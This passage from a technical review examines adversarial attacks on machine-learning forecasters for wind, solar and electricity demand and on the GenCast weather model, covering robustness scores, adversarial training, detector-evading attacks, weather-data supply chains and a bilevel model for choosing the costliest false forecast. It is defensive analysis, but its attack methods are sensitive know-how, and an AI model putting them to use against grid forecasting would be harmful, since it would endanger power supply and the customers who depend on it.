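The farm model behaved very differently. Its error rose by 2.4 points, and because the attack pushes each forecast away from the truth, the forecasts probably moved only slightly more than that, which is well within the 10% limit. In one example, the attacker needed changes twenty times as large, or about 10 m/s, to make the farm forecast closely follow a chosen target. The false wind speeds then had much the same shape as the false power forecast. Heinrich and colleagues took this as a sign that the model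 was behaving in a physically correct way, because it forecast high afternoon power when given high afternoon wind speeds.

Adversarial training helped the national model far more than the farm model. It raised the national model's error without an attack by about a fifth and removed nearly all the damage from the attack. For the farms, it raised the error without an attack by 0.34 points and lowered the error under attack by only 0.31. By a rough linear estimate, adversarial training reduces average error only if attacks are present more than about 2.5% of the time for the national model and more than half the time for a farm.

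### Measuring whether the attacker succeeded

RMSE does not show whether a targeted attack worked, since a forecast can be badly wrong without being anywhere near what the attacker wanted. Heinrich and colleagues therefore built a robustness score from two parts, each between 0 (very vulnerable) and 1 (very robust). One part measures the damage to accuracy:

performance score = exp( 1 − attacked error / clean error ), capped at 1

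The other measures movement towards the attacker's goal:

deformation score = exp( 1 − distance to target before / distance to target after ), capped at 1

If an attack doubles the error from 5% to 10% of capacity, the performance score is exp(1 − 2), or 0.37. If the attack also shortens the distance to the target from 30% to 10%, the deformation score is exp(1 − 3), or 0.14. The total score is normally the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.20 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so a model gets a high total only if both scores are high.

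The targeted attacks tried to produce forecasts that rose, fell, stayed constant or zigzagged over the eight hours. The ordinary national model's total score was 0.01 for the rising shape and 0.00 for the others, while the farm models scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Even the zigzag, which no real national wind output would follow, was easy to impose on the national model. The attacker could evidently control the forecast for single hours, which Zhang and colleagues found much harder with some general-purpose forecasters. After adversarial training, the national model scored between 0.69 and 0.79, though the attack still succeeded on some individual forecasts.

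The goal of the semi-targeted attacks was to push the forecast into one of four bands, each a quarter of capacity wide. The national model scored at most 0.10 before adversarial training and at least 0.46 after it. The farm models scored at least 0.78 in every case.

The score divides by the clean error, so it favors inaccurate models, as percentage increases did among the general-purpose forecasters. An attack that added 5 points to the error would give the national model a performance score of 0.39 but the farm model 0.68. The score also treats an attack as a failure if the forecast was already in the attacker's band, because the distance to the band starts at zero. This probably explains why the national model's deformation score was 0.59 for the lowest band and no more than 0.18 for the others, since German wind output is often below a quarter of capacity even without an attack. The errors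 in percent of capacity are safer for comparing models.

### Why the national model moved so far

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the number of inputs, 42,500 against eight. They point out that real national forecasters also use maps of pressure, temperature and humidity, which would give an attacker even more inputs to alter. But the two models also differ in nearly everything else, including the type of network, the use of past output, the size of the area, the country and the length of the training data, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap.

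After adversarial training, the attack raised the national model's error by only 1.55 points, even though the model had the same 42,500 inputs and ResNet-34 design and still received no past output. Neither the number of inputs nor the architecture, therefore, makes a forecaster inevitably vulnerable. Retraining changed only the weights, so the original model's vulnerability came from the weights it learned in ordinary training.

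One likely reason is a shortage of data. Each copy of the national model learned from about 5.2 months of hourly records (roughly 3,800 hours), so it had eleven times as many inputs as hours to learn from. In a linear model, that would leave most of the differences between the weights of neighboring cells undetermined. Each farm model, by contrast, had about 12,000 hours for a handful of inputs. The attacks are consistent with undetermined weights. In the example that Heinrich and colleagues illustrate, the attacker raised the wind in some parts of the map and lowered it in others. The same tactic moved the three-station demand forecaster by 95 MW instead of 45.

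A forecaster with many inputs can withstand random noise and still be very easy to manipulate, because random changes mostly cancel out when there are many of them. In a linear model whose weights are all about the same size, changes chosen by an attacker move the forecast further than random ones by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, which is nearly 3 for eight inputs and about 200 for 42,500.

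To isolate the effect of architecture, different networks would have to face the same attack on the same inputs. Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *FEMUS-Nowcast*, came close to this with solar power. They estimated the current output of a set of solar panels from photographs of the sky, 64 by 64 pixels in three colors, using two published networks and a new one of their own. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 2% of its range, a change that is hard to see, and altered 30% of the test images. These are the RMSEs in kilowatts under the most harmful attack:

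| Network | Sunny, clean | Sunny, attacked | Cloudy, clean | Cloudy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNSET (convolutional) | 0.80 | 4.00 | 3.32 | 6.66 |
| Simple neural network | 0.55 | 8.74 | 3.20 | 16.05 |
| FEMUS (convolutional) | 0.41 | 3.28 | 3.04 | 7.62 |

On sunny days, the simple network's error under attack was more than twice that of either convolutional network, although its error without an attack was lower than SUNSET's. So a network's design or training can greatly affect its robustness to attack, even when the data are the same. This result does not help explain the German gap, because the convolutional network was the more fragile one in that case.

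The averages in the table include the 70% of images that the attacker did not alter. On the altered images alone, the average errors in sunny weather come to roughly 16 kW for the simple network, 7 kW for SUNSET and 6 kW for FEMUS. The attack multiplied the simple network's error by 16 on sunny days and by only 5 on cloudy days, but it added more kilowatts of error on cloudy days.

The attacker could not alter the farm model's 12 hours of past output measurements, which may have limited how far the forecast shifted, especially in the first hours. This explanation remains untested, but if it is correct, the damage should grow from the first hour to the eighth. The farm model may also have learned to discount its wind forecasts because they were often wrong. A clean test would change one thing at a time, for example by giving the national network regional averages instead of full maps, or by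 adding past output to its inputs. Heinrich and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run both tests.

They also suggest building a regional forecast by scaling up forecasts for individual farms. If each farm's forecast stayed within the limit set by its turbines' power curve, the regional forecast would stay within the corresponding regional limit. It is an open question whether such a forecast would be as accurate as one made from maps.

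### Solar forecasts and the hours of darkness

Evidence from solar power suggests that a forecaster with few inputs can still be vulnerable. In the doctoral dissertation *Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting*, Tang (2021) trained a neural network to predict sunlight at a solar plant in Zhejiang, China, at 15-minute intervals up to two days ahead. The network had only nine inputs: temperature, pressure, humidity, wind speed, wind direction, and the month, day, hour and minute. The attacker could change each input by 1% of its range.

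Over the first week of 2020, the network's RMSE was 21.0 W/m² on clean data, 49.7 under a single-step attack, and 94.2 under an attack with 40 smaller steps. The attacker could apparently alter the time stamp as well as the weather, which makes little sense in practice because a forecaster knows the time. One percent of the range of hours is about 14 minutes. On a clear winter day with a peak of 800 W/m², a 14-minute clock error would justify an RMSE of about 26 W/m² for the day, but the attack moved the forecast by at least 73. Tiny changes in temperature, humidity and wind cannot justify the rest, so much of this response was excess too.

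Tang's network was probably vulnerable because of the way it fitted its data. Tusher and colleagues call clouds the primary source of uncertainty in solar output, but the network had no cloud data. An error of 21 W/m² is remarkably low for a forecast made two days ahead without it. The network went through its training data 10,000 times and may have learned fine distinctions in the weather readings that have no physical meaning. An attacker can exploit such distinctions even when the network has few inputs.

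No attack can raise a solar forecast at night if the forecaster has learned that night means zero, and Tang's attacked forecasts did stay near zero at night. Tang had to drop MAPE as a measure because so many of the true values are zero. RMSE over the full day understates the daytime error because it includes the hours of darkness, which are easy to forecast. Zhejiang has about ten hours of daylight in January, so if all the error fell in those hours, a full-day RMSE of 94 W/m² would correspond to a daytime RMSE of about 146 W/m².

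Tang argues that the attack would be hard for a person to notice because the attacked forecasts are correctly zero at night. During the day, however, they fell hundreds of watts below zero, which is physically impossible and which a one-line check would catch. Anyone can also calculate the maximum possible sunlight from the position of the sun. To keep the forecast plausible, an attacker can only lower it on a cloudless day and can do little except raise it on a heavily overcast day. Attackers have the most room for a believable error on days of broken cloud, when unattacked forecasts are also poor.

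To test whether the attack carried over to a different kind of model, Tang fed the falsified Zhejiang data to a statistical forecaster based on a weighted sum of the inputs. Its RMSE rose from 24.7 to 73.6 W/m², somewhat less than the neural network's, partly because this model never predicts negative sunlight. A second test used daily averages from Massachusetts and five weather variables. Changes limited to 1% raised the error from 14.0 to 91.2 W/m², and changes limited to 2% raised it to 157.0. These increases are hard to believe, because a 1% change in each of five inputs would normally move such a model's forecast by a few percent of its range, but here the forecast moved by about a fifth of the full range of daily sunlight. Either the model was extraordinarily sensitive to its inputs around the test days or the changes were larger than the stated limit.

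Kuzlu, Sarp, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of deceptive data attacks with adversarial machine learning*, also found that a neural network trained on public solar data was vulnerable. Tusher and colleagues point out that this study used only single-step attacks and did not test a defense. Single-step attacks may understate the vulnerability, since Tang's repeated attack did nearly twice as much damage as the single-step one. Tusher and colleagues found the opposite with their sky images, where one step did more harm than many. But their measurements of image quality show that the repeated attack changed the pixels less, so it had not made all the change it was allowed. The worst case for those networks is probably worse than the table shows.

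Adversarial training gave contradictory results for solar power. In Tang's experiment, it cut the error under attack from 94.2 to 63.7 W/m² but raised the error on clean data over the full year from 22.4 to 56.1 W/m². An operator would have been better off with the ordinary network under the single-step attack. Tusher and colleagues report almost no such drawback. Their retrained FEMUS network kept its sunny-day error to 0.44 kW or less under the attacks used in its training, and to 0.54 kW under a stronger one. However, the paper's pseudocode takes the altered training images from the test set. Unless this is a slip in the notation, the network was trained on some of the images used to test it.

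### Larger changes to a single turbine

Two recent studies of a Chinese wind turbine examine the effect of raising the perturbation limit. In *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM on hourly records of wind speed, wind direction, temperature and past output. Its MAPE on clean data was 12.0%. Their attack altered the 60 most influential inputs to lower or raise the forecast. The black-box version used a substitute LSTM.

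| Limit, as a share of each input's range | White-box, lowered | White-box, raised | Black-box, lowered | Black-box, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.1% | 16.4% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| 5% | 20.2% | 25.9% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| 10% | 33.0% | 37.7% | 28.4% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 48.4% | 57.9% | 43.7% | 51.6% |

Even an accurate forecaster could produce the largest errors if it were given false wind speeds. If the recorded speeds ranged from 0 to 20 m/s, a 20% limit would let the attacker add 4 m/s. Raising the wind speed from 8 to 12 m/s would take the idealized turbine from 30% of its rated power to full power, and an accurate forecaster would predict that increase. Min and colleagues suggest that people and monitoring systems might miss the attack because the false forecasts rise and fall with the true ones. However, an operator with a second weather source would have a good chance of noticing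 a 4 m/s difference.

The black-box attack did nearly as much damage as the white-box one, but the substitute was almost a copy of the target. *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a single turbine from the same dataset, used a simpler recurrent network as the substitute. With perturbations limited to about a fifth of the range, the attack raised the MAPE to 49% with full knowledge of the model and to 34% without it. The comparison is rough because the two attacks differed in other ways, but it fits the usual finding that attacks transfer best between similar models.

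### Attacks that also avoid a detector

In the companion study, Min and colleagues also filtered the forecaster's inputs through a network trained to turn altered inputs back into clean ones. This reduced the error from 49% to 19%. However, their attacker computed the false inputs from the forecaster alone and did not try to get past the filter.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, considered an attacker who does take the defense into account. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary weather data, in this case using the links between neighboring time periods. Data that it rebuilds badly are suspicious. The attacker then pursues two aims at once, which amounts to

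maximize ( forecast error − c × rebuilding error )

within the perturbation limit. With c at zero, this is an ordinary untargeted attack. As c rises, the attacker gives up some damage in return for data that look more normal to the detector. Liang and colleagues report a favorable balance between the two.

The trade-off depends on the kind of response the attacker exploits. An excess response usually requires an odd pattern, such as wind that rises in one cell and falls in the next, which a detector trained on normal weather patterns can pick up. A justified response requires only a plausible forecast of a windier day, which may add little to the reconstruction error. This kind of detector should therefore protect a fragile model better than a sound one, whose main weakness is that it responds to plausible weather data even when the data are false.

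Liang and colleagues make a further white-box assumption, that the attacker knows the detector's gradients as well as the forecaster. Operators would benefit from knowing how much damage the false data can do while setting off no more alarms than ordinary weather does, and how much of that damage remains when the attacker has to guess how the detector works.

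## Weather data services and weather models as points of attack

In the experiments on demand, wind and solar forecasts, the attacker changed weather data just before a power forecaster used them. Chao and colleagues attacked weather inputs because they considered these more vulnerable than a forecaster's other inputs. Weather data pass through several organizations before reaching a utility, and an attacker could falsify them at any of these. The choice of organization affects how much of the false value survives and how many utilities receive it.

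| Stage | Who controls the data | Who checks them | Who receives a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites | Mostly national weather and space agencies | The agencies, then the weather centers that use the data | Potentially everyone who uses a weather forecast, in diluted form |
| Global weather model | A weather center, such as Europe's ECMWF or the American agency NOAA | Automatic checks at the center | Every service that uses the model |
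| Commercial weather service | The company | The company | All its customers for that location |
| Weather feed at the utility | The utility or grid operator | Its own staff and software | One utility |

### How a weather center dilutes a false reading

A global weather model needs a starting value at every point of a regular grid, but instruments lie scattered between those points. Weather centers fill the grid through data assimilation, which combines new readings with a short forecast made from earlier ones, called the background. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, describe it as a balance between two errors: the distance from the readings and the distance from the background. For a single temperature x, a simple version is

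minimize (x − b)² / σ_b² + Σ (x − yᵢ)² / σ_o²

Here b is the background, each yᵢ is a reading, and σ_b and σ_o are their typical errors. A source with a smaller typical error has more influence on the estimate.

Suppose the background and four nearby stations all put the temperature at 10°C, each with a typical error of 1°C. If an attacker makes one station report 15°C, the estimate rises only to 11°C, the average of the five values. The center's automatic checks may also reject the reading. They compare each value with earlier values, its neighbors and the best existing estimate, and a 5-degree gap between a station and the background would be about 3.5 times the usual size. A false reading of 12°C would be more likely to pass, but it would raise the estimate by only 0.4 degrees.

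A single station usually has even less weight than this, because satellites supply about 90% of the data. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 weather satellites run by American agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. A station in a remote area with few other observations would have more weight.

The model spreads the effects of whatever remains of the false value to other places as the forecast runs, and some of them carry over into the next background. No further averaging of this kind takes place after the model has run, so someone who adds five degrees to one utility's copy of tomorrow's temperature shifts that utility's input by the full five degrees and nobody else's. A commercial weather service is an especially attractive target because a false value in its finished product reaches every customer undiluted.

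Station readings also reach utilities without going through assimilation, as the temperature histories used to fit demand models. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020), in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*, explain that government archives of these readings contain many gaps and errors, so many power companies buy cleaned data from commercial vendors. The cleaned data may still have many defects, but many forecasters were using them "in full faith". One or two false readings left in such a history would do little harm, because three years of hourly data contain about 26,000 values.

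### False storms in GenCast

Dilution makes it hard to falsify a forecast by tampering with a few instruments, unless the weather model reacts strongly to tiny changes in its input. Imgrund and colleagues tested this on GenCast, a Google model that they considered the leading AI weather system in 2025. GenCast takes two successive states of the atmosphere, predicts the state 12 hours later, and repeats this to forecast further ahead. It is a diffusion model, which starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible weather map.

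The attacker is assumed to have full access to the model. This would be a strong assumption for a utility's private demand model, but Google has published GenCast's parameters. The attacker picks a place, a time and a kind of weather, then searches for small changes to the two starting states that push the forecast that way. The search uses the model's gradients, as the attack on Swiss demand forecasts did. Exact gradients would take too much computation because GenCast has many refinement steps, so Imgrund and colleagues used a shortened version of the process.

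They chose 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centers, paired each with a random date in 2022, and altered the data from two days before that date. The grid had 65,160 points with roughly 80 values at each. They counted an event as extreme if its departure from the seasonal norm ranked in the top 1% of yearly maxima.

| Forecast | Noise needed for an extreme event | Average increase at the 0.25% limit | Detection rate |
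|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

In the experiments by Imgrund and colleagues, the attacker could alter every value on the grid. The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages measure how much noise the attack adds, compared with the typical error of the background. If that error were 1°C, noise of 0.08% would be less than a thousandth of a degree. The paper also calls the percentage an "increase in noise". If that means growth in the total noise, the typical change would be about 0.04°C. Either amount is far smaller than ordinary measurement error.

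The attack could also hide real weather. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three historical disasters. The rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, disappeared from the forecast for the target region, and the storm weakened plausibly over the sea. Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall moved away from New Orleans. The European heat wave of 2006 vanished too, but the attack overshot and produced forecasts of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea, which a human forecaster would probably question. Imgrund and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

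These results don't establish how much of GenCast's response was excessive. The real atmosphere also amplifies small disturbances, so an accurate model should be somewhat sensitive to its starting state. Ordinary errors in the data are much larger than the attacker's changes and don't normally cause a 25-degree error two days later, but they are not arranged to do the most harm. If a physics-based weather model also forecast hurricanes from the altered starting states, the atmosphere's own instability would explain the response, whereas if it forecast ordinary weather, GenCast's response would be excessive.

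### What the detection test can catch

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a weather center could spot the attack. They assumed that the defender knew the natural noise in the data exactly, which no real center does, and could check whether the altered data contained more noise than they should. This test caught about 3% of the false wind and temperature forecasts and 0.2% of the false precipitation forecasts. Two older attacks needed much more noise to produce the same events, and the test caught at least 95% of their false forecasts in every case but one.

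The paper does not give the test's false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how far these low figures exceed what chance would produce. The test also measures only the total amount of noise. The attacker's changes form a pattern that pushes the model in one direction, and a defender with a copy of the model could search for such patterns. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defense, but their experiment supports this only for tests of total noise.

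Imgrund and colleagues also doubt that checking AI forecasts against a physics-based model would be enough. A center that ran the check only when the AI model predicted extreme weather would miss an attack that hid a storm. A daily comparison would avoid this problem, but a disagreement would still not prove tampering, because GenCast sometimes predicts extreme events earlier and more accurately than older models do. They therefore recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. This recommendation is sweeping, given that nobody has yet carried out the attack all the way from an instrument to a forecast.

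### Could one satellite do it?

Imgrund and colleagues changed the grid that assimilation produces rather than any satellite's data, though they present their attack as comparable to tampering with one satellite. Their arguments for the size of the change are reasonable. A satellite in polar orbit passes over every part of the Earth about twice a day, so it could influence the whole grid. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's system, and the average one accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error, so a limit of 0.25% looks cautious.

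The pattern of the simulated changes is harder to justify. The simulated attacker can adjust millions of values separately, including wind, temperature and humidity at many heights, while a satellite operator controls only that satellite's measurements. Assimilation combines these with data from other sources to produce grid values, and because it links neighboring points, it could smooth away much of a finely tuned pattern. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to act before assimilation, but they argue that their limits are conservative and that newer models that take in raw observations directly would let an attacker calculate false observations without this obstacle.

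Timing is another difficulty. The attack calculates its changes from the finished grid, but a satellite operator would have to send false data before the center had produced that grid. The attacker could use a short forecast instead, but its errors would be many times larger than the changes the attack makes, and it is not known whether those changes would still work. A weather center also issues new forecasts every few hours from new data, so the attacker would have to keep sending false data until someone acted on a resulting forecast. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that these repeated updates could help an attacker, who could spread smaller changes over a longer period.

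An attacker without the model's parameters would need much more time. Black-box attacks often require at least 1,000 queries, which would take about 500 days at a center that runs its model once every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a substitute model on the center's published forecasts, but that would also take a long time.

The experiment is best read as a measure of GenCast's sensitivity, and it probably overestimates what one satellite operator could achieve. A direct test would falsify a single satellite's readings, run them through a working assimilation system, and then run the weather model on the result.

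### Changing the forecast for one region

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who want a particular false forecast for a few places and no change anywhere else. Such an attack would be harder to notice than one that drastically changed the whole weather map. In one example, a false forecast of heavy rain over Iowa might lead farmers to delay planting and let a speculator profit from the effect on crop prices.

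Deng and colleagues first tried existing methods, including the targeted attack that Heinrich and colleagues had designed for wind power. That attack produced the false rain, but it also visibly changed the input data far from Iowa and disturbed the natural resemblance between neighboring places. Deng and colleagues therefore judged attacks by three standards: the altered data should stay close to the originals; the forecast should reach the chosen values in the target area and stay the same outside it; and each altered value should resemble its neighbors in space and time about as much as values in real weather data do.

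Their own method, FABLE, separates the data into broad patterns and fine detail and puts more of the change into the fine detail. They tested attacks on daily rainfall and temperature at 1,320 points across North America from 2020 to 2023, again with full access to the model. They report that FABLE hit its targets about as well as earlier methods while keeping the altered data more realistic and closer to the originals.

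Like the attack on GenCast, FABLE changes gridded data rather than the instrument readings used to produce them. Its changes may be even harder to reproduce by falsifying readings, because they rely on fine detail and assimilation tends to smooth out small differences between neighboring points. Gridded data can look natural even when no combination of false readings would have produced them.

Attackers could also corrupt a weather model's training data. Deng and colleagues describe work by Chichifoi and colleagues on temperature models that several organizations train together without pooling their data. Corrupting a small share of participants was enough to distort forecasts over large regions.

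### From false weather to false power forecasts

Neither the team that attacked GenCast nor Deng and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts of demand, wind power or solar power. Both teams discuss earlier attacks on renewable energy forecasts, but their own experiments covered only weather forecasts. The results still give some idea of what a power forecaster would face.

An attacker could greatly distort a wind power forecast without adding hurricane-force winds. For the idealized turbine that reaches full output at 12 m/s, a false forecast of 12 m/s instead of 6 m/s raises the predicted output from 12.5% of capacity to 100%. The 30.7 m/s that Imgrund and colleagues could add would be less useful, because a good forecaster would predict little power in a storm. The two-day lead time roughly matches the later hours of a day-ahead forecast. When New England's operator publishes its forecast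 at 05:30, the last hour of the next day is still about 42 hours away, and the weather model has to run some hours before publication.

An attack on the weather model would offer less control over the details of the wind map. The German national wind model that Heinrich and colleagues attacked used maps of 8,500 cells, while GenCast's one-degree grid has only about 110 points over an area of that size. A weather service would have to fill in the values between those points, so the attacker could not freely raise the wind in one cell and lower it in the next, which is the tactic that changed the German forecast so much.

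Most of the damage would therefore come from the power model's justified response to a believable forecast of a windy day. Adversarial training should not remove that response. Comparing several weather services would help less than usual if they all relied on the same manipulated model.

Imgrund and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could measure this by feeding GenCast's false winds into a wind power model such as the German one and comparing the resulting error with the error caused by altering that model's inputs directly.

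### A thermometer in Paris

The best-documented case of suspected tampering with a weather instrument involves bets on the temperature in Paris. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that users of the betting platform Polymarket twice won money on unexpected temperature spikes in April 2026. The official reading came from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month. Météo-France, the national weather agency, filed a criminal complaint after its technicians examined the data and inspected the station.

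In a statement carried by Newswav, Météo-France cited physical findings on one of its instruments. Newswav put the winnings from the Polymarket bet at $34,000. Some commentators suggested that someone had warmed the sensor with a hair dryer, but nobody had verified this. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) left open the possibility of a coincidence. These reports all date from the first weeks of the investigation. They establish a suspicion serious enough for a complaint, but they don't establish who, if anyone, tampered with the sensor or how.

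The bets depended on the sensor's own reading, so a false value would have directly affected the payout. A weather model would have averaged a brief spike with other data or rejected it, so any effect on electricity forecasts was probably negligible. To mislead a grid operator this way, an attacker would need to alter readings from many stations or find a forecaster that uses one station's readings directly.

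The case matters mainly for the motive it reveals. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reported in August that weather betting on Kalshi, another prediction market, had grown 500% in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion in annual volume. Kalshi had just agreed to settle some of these bets using data from The Weather Company, a commercial forecaster. As more money depends on commercial weather data, more people have a reason to falsify it, and a gambler could corrupt a utility's data without any interest in electricity.

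### The 2018 attack on a forecasting supplier

Research papers sometimes cite an attack from 2018 as evidence that the threat to demand forecasts is real. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, mention a 2018 cyberattack on "a major U.S. load forecasting service provider" without naming the provider or citing a source. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, is even less specific, listing "the cyberattack on U.S. power grid in 2018" as a major incident in a passage on falsified data.

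Both probably refer to the attack on Energy Services Group, a Massachusetts company, on March 29, 2018. The company handled data for gas pipelines and supplied electricity retailers with prices and demand models, which the retailers used to bill customers and decide how much power to buy. This identification is inferred from the date and the company's business.

If this is the right incident, it was an outage. Providence Business News' *Cyberattack bleeds into utility space with billing delays* quoted a consultant, Michael Harris, who said nobody had been able to use the company's pricing platform for days. He warned that retailers without its demand models might buy too much or too little power and have to correct the difference in the spot market. PJM saw no effect on its grid. Sobczak (2018), in *Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat*, reported that gas and electricity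 kept flowing and that people familiar with the response suspected ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays. Neither article reports a falsified forecast.

The attack shows how many companies can depend on one small supplier. Energy Services Group had at most 200 employees but more than 300 energy clients, which served over 9 million customers in the United States, Canada and Japan, according to BloombergQuint's *IBM Vet Leads Company Behind Pipeline System Shut by Attack*. Those clients knew at once that something was wrong. Duke Energy cut its connection to the company, and retailers in Texas switched to manual methods. Clients would have no such warning if a supplier sent false data while seeming to work normally.

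### Official guidance on outside data

American officials have recognized weather data as a possible target since at least 2021. A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021) describes a research project at Brookhaven National Laboratory to build a tool and database for assessing and countering cyberattacks on short-term forecasting data, including weather and demand. The department warns that compromised data could leave an operator short of reserves or lead it to run the wrong plants at unnecessary cost. The fact sheet sets no requirements for weather companies.

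Guidance for gas pipelines deals more directly with problems at a supplier. Sobczak reported that after the 2018 attack, the American Gas Association reminded its members of a federal recommendation to "segregate and protect" critical pipeline equipment from the business networks that handle scheduling and billing. This separation can stop an intruder from moving from a supplier's systems to pipeline controls, but it offers little protection against false weather data, because a forecaster has to accept weather data from outside.

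Guidance on this problem would have to cover the data as well as the networks. It could require a weather company to prove that a forecast arrived as sent, record later corrections, and tell its customers promptly about suspected tampering. These measures would not catch a false reading introduced at a station or satellite, because the company would deliver unaltered a forecast that was already wrong. Neither the fact sheet nor the pipeline recommendation establishes what binding grid security rules now require of weather suppliers.

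## Simulations of unit commitment, reserves and dispatch on biased forecasts

False weather data harm a power system only if they change which plants are running when customers need power. Suppose real demand will be 9,000 MW, and the operator commits enough plants to cover its forecast plus a 3% reserve.

| Forecast | Reserve | Capacity committed | Capacity minus real demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 MW | 240 MW | 8,240 MW | −760 MW |
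| 9,000 MW | 270 MW | 9,270 MW | +270 MW |
| 10,000 MW | 300 MW | 10,300 MW | +1,300 MW |

The low forecast leaves a 760 MW gap, which the operator must fill with imports and fast-starting plants or shed load. The high forecast leads the operator to commit 1,030 MW of unneeded capacity, which mainly wastes money. With illustrative prices, starting and idling those plants at $30 per MW would cost about $31,000. Filling the gap for one hour with emergency power at $500 per MWh, when ordinary power costs $50, would add $342,000. If the gap went unfilled for that hour and the outage cost customers $10,000 per MWh, the loss would be $7.6 million.

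A 3% reserve runs out once the forecast is 262 MW too low, an error of 2.9%. Because the reserve is a percentage of the forecast, it also shrinks from 270 to 240 MW. This reduction accounts for only 30 MW of the shortfall, so the main weakness is that the reserve was small to begin with. The operator also gets no warning, because its reserve is exactly the required 3% of the false forecast.

The operator can only commit whole plants, which narrows the gap a little. If every plant had a capacity of 500 MW, the operator would need 17 of them to reach 8,240 MW. Together they could supply 8,500 MW, reducing the gap to 500 MW.

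### The cost of ordinary errors

Even without an attacker, forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high by the same amount can have different costs. Wang and Wu (2017), in *Improving economic values of day-ahead load forecasts to real-time power system operations*, built this asymmetry into their forecasting models by penalizing the two kinds of error differently. Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021), in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, measured it on a standard test grid with 30 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. Their grid had six generators and three batteries. They simulated 10,000 forecasts for each hour, with errors of up to 10%, scheduled the generators on each forecast and then adjusted the schedule to meet real demand. An error of a given size usually cost more when the forecast was too low.

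They then trained forecasters to minimize this cost instead of the squared error. Their ordinary neural network had a MAPE of 5.36% and raised generation costs by an average of 22.3% compared with a perfect forecast. The cost-trained network was slightly less accurate, at 5.49%, but raised costs by 19.2%. It overestimated demand 54% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary network.

The harm from forecast errors also depended on the time of day. Errors did little harm between 7 a.m. and noon, when demand was steady and the batteries still held plenty of energy. They did the most harm between 3 and 7 p.m., when demand was rising and the grid had less room to adjust. An attacker seeking to do damage would therefore care about the direction and timing of an error as well as its size.

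### The attacker's problem contains the operator's

An attacker who wants to raise costs has to predict how the operator will respond to a false forecast. A bilevel model expresses this by placing one optimization problem inside another:

maximize K(s, D) by choosing the false inputs x̃

subject to |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

where s minimizes c(s) among all schedules that meet the forecast f(x̃)

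Here x contains the true inputs and s is the operator's schedule. The operator chooses s to minimize c(s), the cost it expects. The attacker, who controls the altered inputs x̃ but not s, tries to maximize K(s, D), the cost of meeting real demand D once the operator has chosen s.

A dispatch problem with two generators shows how to solve such a model. Plant A produces power at $20 per MWh and plant B at $50, and each can produce up to 100 MW. For a forecast of L, the operator chooses outputs a and b to

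minimize 20a + 50b

subject to a + b = L, 0 ≤ a ≤ 100, 0 ≤ b ≤ 100

Real demand is 150 MW, and the attacker can move the forecast by up to 15 MW either way. The operator buys any missing power at $200 per MWh and sells any surplus at $10.

No solver can directly handle "maximize this, given that someone else is minimizing that." But for a linear problem like this one, a schedule is the cheapest if and only if it satisfies the operator's limits and a short list of optimality conditions:

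20 − λ + μ_a − ν_a = 0

50 − λ + μ_b − ν_b = 0

μ_a(100 − a) = 0, ν_a · a = 0

μ_b(100 − b) = 0, ν_b · b = 0

with no μ or ν below zero. The number λ is the cost of serving one more megawatt. Each μ can be positive only when its plant is at full output, and each ν only when its plant is at zero. The attacker can replace the operator's whole problem with these conditions and solve a single problem.

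These conditions force the attacker to accept the operator's least-cost schedule. With a forecast of 135 MW, an attacker free to choose the schedule would run plant B at 100 MW and plant A at 35 MW, at a cost of $5,700. But plant A would then be neither full nor idle, so μ_a and ν_a would both be zero and λ would be 20. The second condition would then make ν_b at least 30, which is allowed only if plant B is at zero, and here it is running at 100 MW. The schedule that satisfies all the conditions is a = 100 and b = 35, with λ = 50 and μ_a = 30.

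That schedule costs $3,750, and the missing 15 MW costs another $3,000, for a total of $6,750. With a correct forecast, the total would have been $4,500. Raising the forecast to 165 MW makes the total $5,100, so the attacker does best by lowering it.

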